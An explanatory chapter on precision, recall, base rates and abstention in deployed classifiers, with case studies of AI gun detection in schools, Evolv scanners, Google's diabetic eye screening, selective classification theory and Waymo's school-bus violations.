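In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

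$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to the same detector with different numbers of armed people.

| Armed people per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99.1% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

A developer would measure a precision of 99.9 percent on a test set that is half guns and half other objects, but a customer would get 1 percent because guns are much rarer among the objects the detector scans in practice. This could happen even if the test were honest and the guns looked the same in both places.

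For half of all alarms to be true, the false positive rate must equal $\pi r/(1-\pi)$. With 10 guns per million people, that is about 0.001 percent, or one false alarm for every 101,000 unarmed people. This rate is a hundred times lower than the one in the example. For 90 percent precision, the rate must be about one in 900,000.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If each alarm leads to a quick look inside a bag, 1,000 needless searches may be acceptable to find 10 guns. The same number of false alarms is much harder to justify if each one brings armed police.

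### The alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for guns in video from a building's existing security cameras. More than 600 schools use it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connected over 7,000 cameras to it. Omnilert has advertised that its software can process 15 frames a second from each camera. At that rate, 7,000 cameras would produce about nine billion frames a day. One false alarm per billion frames would then mean about nine false alarms a day.

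At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School. Omnilert's reviewers checked the image, decided it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it to the school district. The district's safety staff and a police representative cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). But the principal had not noticed the cancellation, and at 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

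Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the school district and the police in November 2026. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that, according to their complaint, eight officers, several with guns drawn, made the boys kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The police found no weapon.

Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted mainly to Allen's hand, although many headlines blamed the bag. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report describes an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip. The software may have learned to treat that position as evidence of a gun, much as an ImageNet model can use a table as a clue to a teapot. Omnilert's spokesman gave The Baltimore Banner a slightly different explanation, which included the lighting and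 the bag's colouring, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who had also seen the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race. But showing that false alarms are equally common for all students would require counting them by group. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part.

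The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). A figure like this can be right for the training data but far too high for a school. Suppose half the training images showed guns. A score of 90 percent then means that images like this one are nine times as common among pictures of guns as among pictures of other things. If one in 100,000 objects on camera is a gun, the odds that this object is a gun are 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009 percent.

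### What human reviewers can correct

According to Matthews' account of the inspector general's findings, Omnilert's reviewers dismissed 96 percent of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County (Newsweek produced the article with the help of an AI assistant). Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. By these figures, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required such a call.

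The software could still have been very accurate by the standards of most vision programs. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts. If they received 5,000, the software flagged about 125,000 objects in two years, or roughly one per camera every six weeks.

The students' lawsuit claims that over 99 percent of the alerts were false positives, which is more than the evidence supports. As Matthews points out, some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The head of school security in Charles County, Maryland, which also uses Omnilert, told The Baltimore Banner that his district had had no false positives. That claim is also too strong, since he described contacting the parents of students whom the system had flagged with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count a toy gun as a false alarm, while the lawsuit apparently does.

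Human review can raise precision a great deal. In the example of a million people, if reviewers dismissed 96 percent of the false alarms and none of the real guns, 40 false alarms would remain and precision would rise from 1 to 20 percent. A second group of reviewers, equally good and with independent errors, would leave fewer than two false alarms and raise precision to 86 percent. But two people looking at the same misleading image may well make the same mistake. The second review did help at Kenwood, where the district's staff rejected an image that Omnilert's staff had accepted.

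The alert had already gone to 15 people by the time it was cancelled. The inspector general found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the text message cancelling it. He recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing. In Charles County, alerts go only to the security team.

Reviewers cannot catch a gun that the software misses, because they see only what it flags. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that the screens in its monitoring centre stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. Reviewers can also cause a miss by dismissing a real gun that the software has flagged.

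Review also takes time. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify an image in as little as three seconds and start a response two seconds later. The district's review at Kenwood took one or two minutes. Nine months earlier, a gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and killed himself in a school cafeteria. The school was using Omnilert's software, which did not detect his pistol. The software did detect the guns of arriving police officers, according to Gizmodo, so it was working on at least some of the cameras.

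The district and the company, which both have an interest in the answer, explained the miss differently. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that district officials said the student was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible. If a camera had even a distant view of the gun, the software failed to recognise it; otherwise, there was nothing to recognise. Omnilert later told Undark that the student had not brandished the weapon in view of the cameras "running visual gun detection", and that it now advises schools to enable the software on every eligible camera. A camera without the software may therefore have recorded the gun.

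The software's recall at Antioch depends on which guns are counted. Omnilert's account implies that it missed no gun visible to a connected camera, but it did miss the shooter's gun, which counts if recall covers every gun in the building. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that shooters usually keep a weapon hidden until shortly before they use it. If nine in ten guns stayed hidden throughout the school day, a program that recognised every visible gun would find only a tenth of the guns in the building.

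In May 2026, a student who survived the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The student argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the software. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* notes that Omnilert could be liable for inadequate disclosure even if the software worked as designed. No court has ruled on the claims.

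### Evolv's scanners in the New York subway

Soon after the shooting, the Nashville district began installing walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, at Antioch. These scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields, rather than cameras, to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people are carrying (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). They can therefore detect a concealed weapon, but the rarity of weapons affects the scanners' precision in the same way.

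New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* lists 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers may carry. Precision was 9 percent (12 of 130 alarms) if all the knives count as correct detections, and zero if only guns count.

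False alarms occurred in 4.3 percent of scans. At that rate, a million passengers would set off about 43,000 false alarms, and the subway has millions of passengers a day. The police did not report how long each scan took or how many officers the trial needed, so the cost of screening on that scale is hard to estimate.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners, including that they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The complaint alleged that the scanners had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles but missed a seven-inch knife, which a student used to stab another student at a school in New York State in October 2022. According to Gizmodo, the scanners also missed an off-duty police officer's gun.

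After the stabbing, school officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent. Undark reports that the school later went back to ordinary metal detectors.

Evolv settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting its products' accuracy and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts, but imposed no fine. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv says it disagrees with the allegations and that the FTC did not challenge the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. That account is generous to Evolv, because the complaint alleged, according to Ferguson's summary, that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

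Raising a scanner's sensitivity means lowering its alarm threshold, so it catches more weapons but also flags more laptops and lunchboxes. If the first example's detector gives guns and other objects scores that follow two bell curves of the same width, its 99 percent recall and 0.1 percent false positive rate put the centres of the curves 5.4 standard deviations apart. That distance determines how much the false positive rate rises as the threshold is lowered to increase recall.

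| Threshold | Guns found out of 10 | False alarms per million people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.75 | 10 | 47% |
| Middle | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Low | 9.99 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds an average of 0.09 more guns per million people but adds 9,000 false alarms, or about 100,000 for each extra gun. At the high threshold, nearly half the alarms are true, but the detector misses one gun in eight. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes that matter here, but whenever the two groups' scores overlap, lowering the threshold similarly brings more and more false alarms for each extra gun found. To improve both precision and recall, a manufacturer has to separate the groups better, for example with a better sensor or more varied training data.

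### Measuring recall when guns are rare

The New York trial measured false alarms reasonably well but provided almost no information about recall on guns. If 10 passengers per million carry a gun, the expected number among 2,749 passengers is 0.03, and there is about a 97% chance that none of them had one. The trial found no guns, but that result was likely whether or not the scanner could detect them.

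A much longer trial would have the same difficulty. By the rule of three, a detector has to find about 300 guns without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 percent. At 10 guns per million people, that means screening 30 million people. Staff would also have to search everyone who passed without an alarm to find any misses. Nobody does this in ordinary use, so people usually learn of a miss only when someone uses the weapon, as at Antioch.

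ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Evolv's scanners found a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025 and, according to NBC Chicago, five knives in Rockford, Illinois. These finds show that the products can detect weapons, but recall also depends on how many weapons they missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well scientifically, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do in the real world.

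The practical alternative is to stage the events, because a tester who carries 300 guns through a scanner knows how many there were. US government investigators run similar tests at airports by trying to smuggle fake weapons and explosives past the staff. In 2015, officers using body scanners at eight airports missed the hidden items in 96 percent of attempts, according to Defense Daily. That result is old and reflects the officers' performance as well as the machines', but years of routine screening would not have revealed it. A more recent audit also used covert tests, but CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that it is classified.

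Who runs the test also matters. Evolv advertised a report by a sports-security research centre as fully independent, but the FTC alleged that the company had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings.

Even an independent staged test measures recall only for the guns, hiding places and camera positions that the testers choose. If all 300 test guns were pistols carried at the hip, a perfect result would be little evidence of how well the system detects a rifle in an instrument case. The testers can add rifles and instrument cases, but they cannot know how often real attackers would use each one, so they cannot know how much weight to give each in the average recall.

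## Eye screening in clinics and systems that may decline to answer

Recall in use is easier to measure for eye screening than for gun detection, because screening leaves a photograph of every patient and specialists can later check the ones the program cleared. Researchers have done this for Google's detector of diabetic eye disease, and its accuracy in routine use was close to its accuracy in trials. But the program gives no grade for about a fifth of the photographs, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

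The program mainly looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage. The program also looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Both conditions can cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

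*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version trained on 128,175 photographs that 54 eye doctors and trainees had graded. This version averages the outputs of ten neural networks to score each photograph for "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema, or both.

Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity". They also report specificity, the share of cases without the disease that the program correctly clears, so a specificity of 98 percent is a false positive rate of 2 percent. The team tested two thresholds it had chosen beforehand on other photographs. The table gives the results on 8,788 American photographs, 683 of which showed referable disease. The last three columns follow from the first two.

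| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90.3% | 98.1% | about 66 | about 154 | 80% |
| Low | 97.5% | 93.4% | about 17 | about 535 | 55% |

The low threshold suits screening better because a missed patient may lose their sight, while a false alarm usually leads only to a visit to a specialist. The threshold worked about as well in another country, with a sensitivity of 96.1 percent and a specificity of 93.9 percent on 1,745 French photographs.

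The ground truth was the majority opinion of seven or eight eye doctors. Individual doctors were less consistent, agreeing with their own first verdict on referable disease 95.8 percent of the time when they regraded an American photograph.

The scores also cover only photographs that most of the doctors considered fully gradable, which were nearly all of the French photographs but only 88 percent of the American ones. A later test on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, also used only gradable photographs, 25,326 in all. The program's sensitivity was 97 percent, compared with 74 percent for the human graders in Thailand's screening programme. Its specificity was 96 percent, slightly lower than the graders' 98 percent.

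### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retinal specialists, which gave it a strong reason to try the program. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The program could in principle return a result within ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

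Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how Google's eye-screening program worked in practice by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics. The program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had designed it to reject those below a certain quality, and the nurses often worked in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. Some photographs were blurred or had dark areas that might have hidden signs of disease.

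Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or time off work. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have ungradable photographs, and that 8 percent of those 200 have referable disease, as in the American test. Then 16 patients need the trip and the other 184 travel unnecessarily. The true share could well be higher than 8 percent, because poor photographs are more common among older people.

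Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The program also ran on remote computers, so a slow internet connection could hold up a clinic. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours. But when the system worked well, it was a real help, particularly to one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

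The researchers responded by having eye specialists review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it took up the time of specialists, who were in short supply.

### Accuracy in clinics

Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a trial of the program's accuracy, very probably the one that Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) describe in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. In that trial, the program graded photographs of 7,651 patients during their visits to nine Thai clinics. For sight-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema), its sensitivity was 91.4 percent and its specificity 95.4 percent. Retina specialists, who also checked every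 photograph as a safety measure, had almost the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 84.8 percent.

The clinics referred 31.5 percent of the patients, some because of poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment on the trial, points out that the trial did not establish whether faster results made patients more likely to attend their appointments, or whether the program saved specialists' time. Patients in poorer countries may also have no access to treatment, even after a correct diagnosis.

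The best evidence on routine use comes from southern India, where the program had screened about 600,000 patients by the time of the study. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023 and asked American eye doctors to grade the photographs. The final sample had 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The paper also lists the system's earlier results, which allow a comparison for sight-threatening disease.

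| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, past photographs, first screening | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thailand, past photographs, second screening | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| Thailand, trial in clinics | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, routine use | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The program did about as well in routine use as in the trial. Its sensitivity was higher in India, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence of an improvement. Many of the authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and both companies had an interest in a good result. However, the authors also published the share of photographs that the program rejected.

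The conditions in India were favourable. Some of the original training photographs came from Aravind, the hospital group that ran the Indian screening, so the distribution shift was probably small. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was good enough, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. Rejecting poor photographs also kept the remaining ones closer to the program's training photographs.

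Another company's program did much worse without these advantages. Its developers had used photographs that experts took in hospitals with fixed cameras, after widening the patients' pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test in which field workers went house to house in 20 regions of India with a handheld camera and no pupil-widening drops. The program found 62.7 percent of the eyes with referable disease, and only 29.6 percent of the eyes it flagged had the disease.

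The Indian results probably make Google's program look slightly more accurate than it is, because Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removed some of the hardest cases. Even so, when the program reported severe or proliferative retinopathy, it was right only 50.7 percent of the time, mainly because just 3.7 percent of patients with gradable photographs had it. Some of the patients it wrongly flagged may have had moderate disease and needed a referral anyway.

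The program referred all 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four of them too low, as moderate, but a moderate grade still leads to a referral. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be about 2 percent. Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has led to referrals for at least 22,200 patients with disease this advanced. If it missed 2 percent of such patients, about another 450 people went without a referral. Among all patients with sight-threatening disease, the program failed to refer 3.7 percent, or roughly 15 of 398 in the sample, and those patients had macular oedema.

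### Coverage and errors on answered cases

Declining to answer is called abstention. A program that can abstain needs two scores. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers, and the error rate on answered cases (researchers call it "selective risk") is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{error rate on answered cases}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answered}}.$$

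In India, the program's coverage was 79.1 percent, while doctors considered 86.9 percent of the same photographs gradable. Coverage was 85.1 percent for patients aged 60 or under and 67.5 percent for older ones, probably because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't widen fully. The published sensitivity therefore leaves out a larger share of older patients.

Some of the rejected photographs came from people with advanced disease. The doctors found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 patients, but four errors and a sensitivity of 97.0 percent correspond to a total of only 132 to 135. The program apparently declined to grade the other 11 to 14. If these refusals counted as misses, its sensitivity would fall to between 88 and 90 percent. The refusals did no harm here because clinics refer patients whose photographs the program can't grade.

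Raising coverage usually lowers accuracy. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 photographs a diagnosis and a confidence score, and its designers can set the minimum score required for it to answer.

| Answered | Declined | Wrong answers | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 6% |
| 900 | 100 | 27 | 3% |
| 800 | 200 | 8 | 1% |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

The first 100 refusals prevent 33 errors and lose 67 correct answers, or about two correct answers for each error. Going from 800 answers to 500 prevents only seven more errors and loses 293 correct answers, or about 42 for each error. A program that declined every photograph would make no errors but would be useless.

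*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two ways to choose a point on this curve. One is to assign penalties to refusals and errors and minimize the total. If the penalty for an error is ten times that for a refusal, answering 800 photographs gives the lowest total in the table, but if it is 100 times as large, answering 500 gives a lower total. The other is to set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a method of this second kind for trained neural networks. On ImageNet, their program could answer for almost 60 percent of the photographs with a guarantee, at 99.9 percent probability, that the correct label would be missing from its top five guesses for at most 2 percent of those it answered. Such a guarantee applies to photographs from the same source as those used to set the threshold, and new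 photographs can easily be harder, as the repeat of ImageNet showed.

### Answering only when every rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that, under certain assumptions, a program that can abstain can have an error rate of exactly zero on the cases it answers. Their method starts with a family of possible rules and discards every rule that gets any training example wrong. For a new case, the program answers only if all the remaining rules give the same answer.

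Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when some measurement of the retina is above a cut-off. The true cut-off is 16, but nobody knows this. In the training data, the highest healthy patient measures 12 and the lowest diseased patient 17, so any cut-off from 12 up to 17 fits. The program answers only when all of these cut-offs give the same result. They all classify a patient at 10 as healthy and a patient at 20 as diseased, so the program answers in both cases. A patient at 15 would be healthy under some cut-offs and diseased under others, so it declines. It can't make an error, because the true cut-off is one of those that fit the data.

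El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. A program that answered a case where two of the remaining rules disagree could be wrong, because either rule might be the true one.

They then worked out how often the program will answer. If there are $|F|$ rules in the family and $m$ training examples, drawn at random from the same population as the new cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

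$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the program will answer at least 99.3 percent of cases and get every answer right. This guarantee requires a small family of rules. With a million rules, it takes about 1.4 million examples to guarantee even 50 percent coverage. The networks of Gulshan and colleagues had 22 million adjustable numbers each. If each number could take only two values, there would be $2^{22{,}000{,}000}$ possible rules, and the formula would guarantee no coverage for any realistic amount of data.

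Coverage can be zero when the family is infinite, even if the rules are simple. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the rules are straight lines separating two classes of points, which lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. For any two neighbouring training points on an arc, some line that fits all the data cuts off the piece between them and another doesn't, so the program must decline every new point, however many examples it has seen. This is a worst case, and the same method does guarantee useful coverage if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The method is also easy to run with straight lines. The program adds the new point to the training data with each label in turn, and declines if a line can still separate the classes both times.

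The guarantee of zero errors holds only if the training labels are correct and the true rule is in the family. One wrong label can invalidate it. If someone labels a healthy patient at 14 as diseased, only cut-offs from 12 up to 14 fit the data. The program will then report disease in a healthy patient at 15, because all the remaining rules agree. Eye doctors who sometimes disagree with their own earlier grades will produce some wrong labels. The remaining rules can also agree on a wrong answer if the disease depends on two measurements and the family uses only one.

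Distribution shift can make the program decline more often or give wrong answers. If a new clinic has different patients but the correct cut-off is still 16, the program will still make no errors, but it may decline far more often because the coverage guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training examples. If the clinic has a new camera that adds 4 to every measurement, the correct cut-off becomes 20, and the program will report disease in healthy patients who measure 18. It cannot detect this from the training data.

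Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, later dropped the assumption that some rule fits perfectly. They showed that a program can still perform as well as the best rule in the family if it is allowed to abstain in some cases. But the best rule may itself make errors, so the result no longer guarantees zero errors. Their exact method takes too much computation to use in practice, so they had to approximate it.

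Google's eye program declines to grade a photograph that looks too poor, instead of using either method. This doesn't help when the photograph is clear but the case is ambiguous. The program had accepted the photographs of all four patients whose disease it graded too low.

### When someone has to act

Abstention works in eye screening because someone else can take over. The clinic treats a refusal as possible disease and refers the patient, which protects recall but lowers the precision of referrals. If every ungradable photograph in the Indian sample led to a referral, those referrals would make up roughly half of the total.

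A car at a junction has to stop or keep going, even when its program declines to identify an object. Suppose the program sees 100 stop signs and 10,000 other objects. It declines to identify 5 of the signs and 100 of the other objects, and gets everything else right, so its error rate on answered cases is zero. If the car keeps going when the program declines, it misses 5 stop signs, and recall is 95 percent. If it stops instead, it obeys every sign but makes 100 unnecessary stops, and precision is 50 percent.

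The car can sometimes avoid this choice by slowing down and looking again, much as the Indian clinics retake a photograph after giving the patient eye drops. But the clinics can spend several minutes on this or ask the patient to come back. At 50 km/h, a car has about seven seconds to look again if the classifier declines to answer 100 metres before the junction, and about one second if it declines at 15 metres.

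## Driverless cars, rare events and the miles needed to prove reliability

In 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, used stop signs to show how much variety a simple task can contain. A stop sign is a red octagon with one word on it, so it should be one of the easiest things for a car to recognise. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* places his talk at the ScaledML conference in February. Roboflow (2020), which sells tools for building vision systems, describes similar material from his talk at a computer vision conference, so he probably used the material twice.

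His examples fall into four groups. Some signs are partly hidden, for example by a branch. Others hang in unusual places instead of on a post. Some don't require every driver to stop, for example because a plate underneath exempts cars turning right. The rest apply only at certain times, such as those on a swinging gate, in a road worker's hand or on a school bus.

More training images should help with hidden signs and unusual mountings, because the sign still means the same thing. In the other cases, a classifier can correctly detect a stop sign while the car is wrong to stop. An American school bus carries its sign on a hinged arm, which stays folded against the side of the bus until children get on or off. The car must stop for the extended sign to avoid endangering children, but it would hold up traffic if it also stopped for folded ones. It therefore has to recognise the sign and work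 out whether it is active and which drivers it applies to.

Tesla collected unusual examples from its customers' cars and added them to its training and test data. Karpathy argued that a company with a product on the road can't stop after handling 95 percent of cases. He also said that Tesla's labelling instructions changed all the time, which means the ground truth changed too. His examples show how varied stop signs are, but they don't include an error rate or the frequency of each kind.

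### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one of them approached a school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

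In December Waymo announced a safety recall, which is a legal procedure for correcting a defect and is unrelated to the recall score. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo's cars are designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on.

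By this account, the cars had detected enough to stop, and the fault was in prediction and in the decision to move again, so a perfect classifier of stop arms would not have corrected it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that staying still for the bus takes priority over getting out of its way. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

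The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and asked the company not to drive while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. One car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which also mentions six violations in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the Austin district's complaint that five of its 19 violations happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

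Nobody outside the company can turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of 1.9 percent in 1,000 encounters, but 0.019 percent in 100,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, along with an explanation of how its cars detect and classify stopped buses and what its remote staff do.

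On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate, calls these findings preliminary.

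The car's query to the human reviewer was a form of abstention, much like an eye program returning no grade for a photograph. Stopping while it waited was also correct, but the reviewer gave the wrong answer. Because the car needed to send a query, recognition was at least part of the problem this time, though the NTSB has not published which answer the software rated more likely. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so ordinary drivers did no better on that occasion.

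The NTSB also began looking into an incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also writes that the safety recall did not fully solve the problem.

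On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also describes the inquiry. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, and it still has to find the causes of those later incidents. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act. The first violation Waymo identified did not lead to a citation.

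Official documents therefore attribute the original fault to driving decisions, and one later incident to a person's mistaken answer. They do not yet show how many of the other incidents began with a failure to recognise the bus or its signals.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The cars can break the law around school buses and still crash much less often than people do. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

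| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure because people don't report about 32 percent of such crashes to the police. Multiplying the human figure by 0.68 undoes this adjustment and shrinks the difference from 82 to about 74 percent, so the result is not very sensitive to it. Waymo did not make this adjustment for serious injuries.

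The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a large advantage for Waymo's cars. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute called for better federal monitoring.

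Carrier Management (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. With so few crashes, chance alone could shift the count by about a quarter either way, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

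These are good results, but they measure the whole system of sensors, software, maps and remote staff. A car might misidentify an object thousands of times without hitting anything, because most objects are not in its path and the car can often slow down in time. It can also recognise everything correctly and still be hit from behind. A crash rate is the better measure of safety, but it can't be converted into the precision or recall of a classifier.

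### What a number of miles can prove

The rule of three works for rates per mile as well as separate trials. If a certain kind of crash happens on average $\lambda$ times per mile, and crashes are independent, the chance of driving $N$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda N}$. A crash-free record of $N$ miles therefore gives an upper bound of about $3/N$ on $\lambda$, at 95% confidence.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

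Any deaths during the test raise the required distance. The table uses the same target rate and the exact probabilities for counts of rare events.

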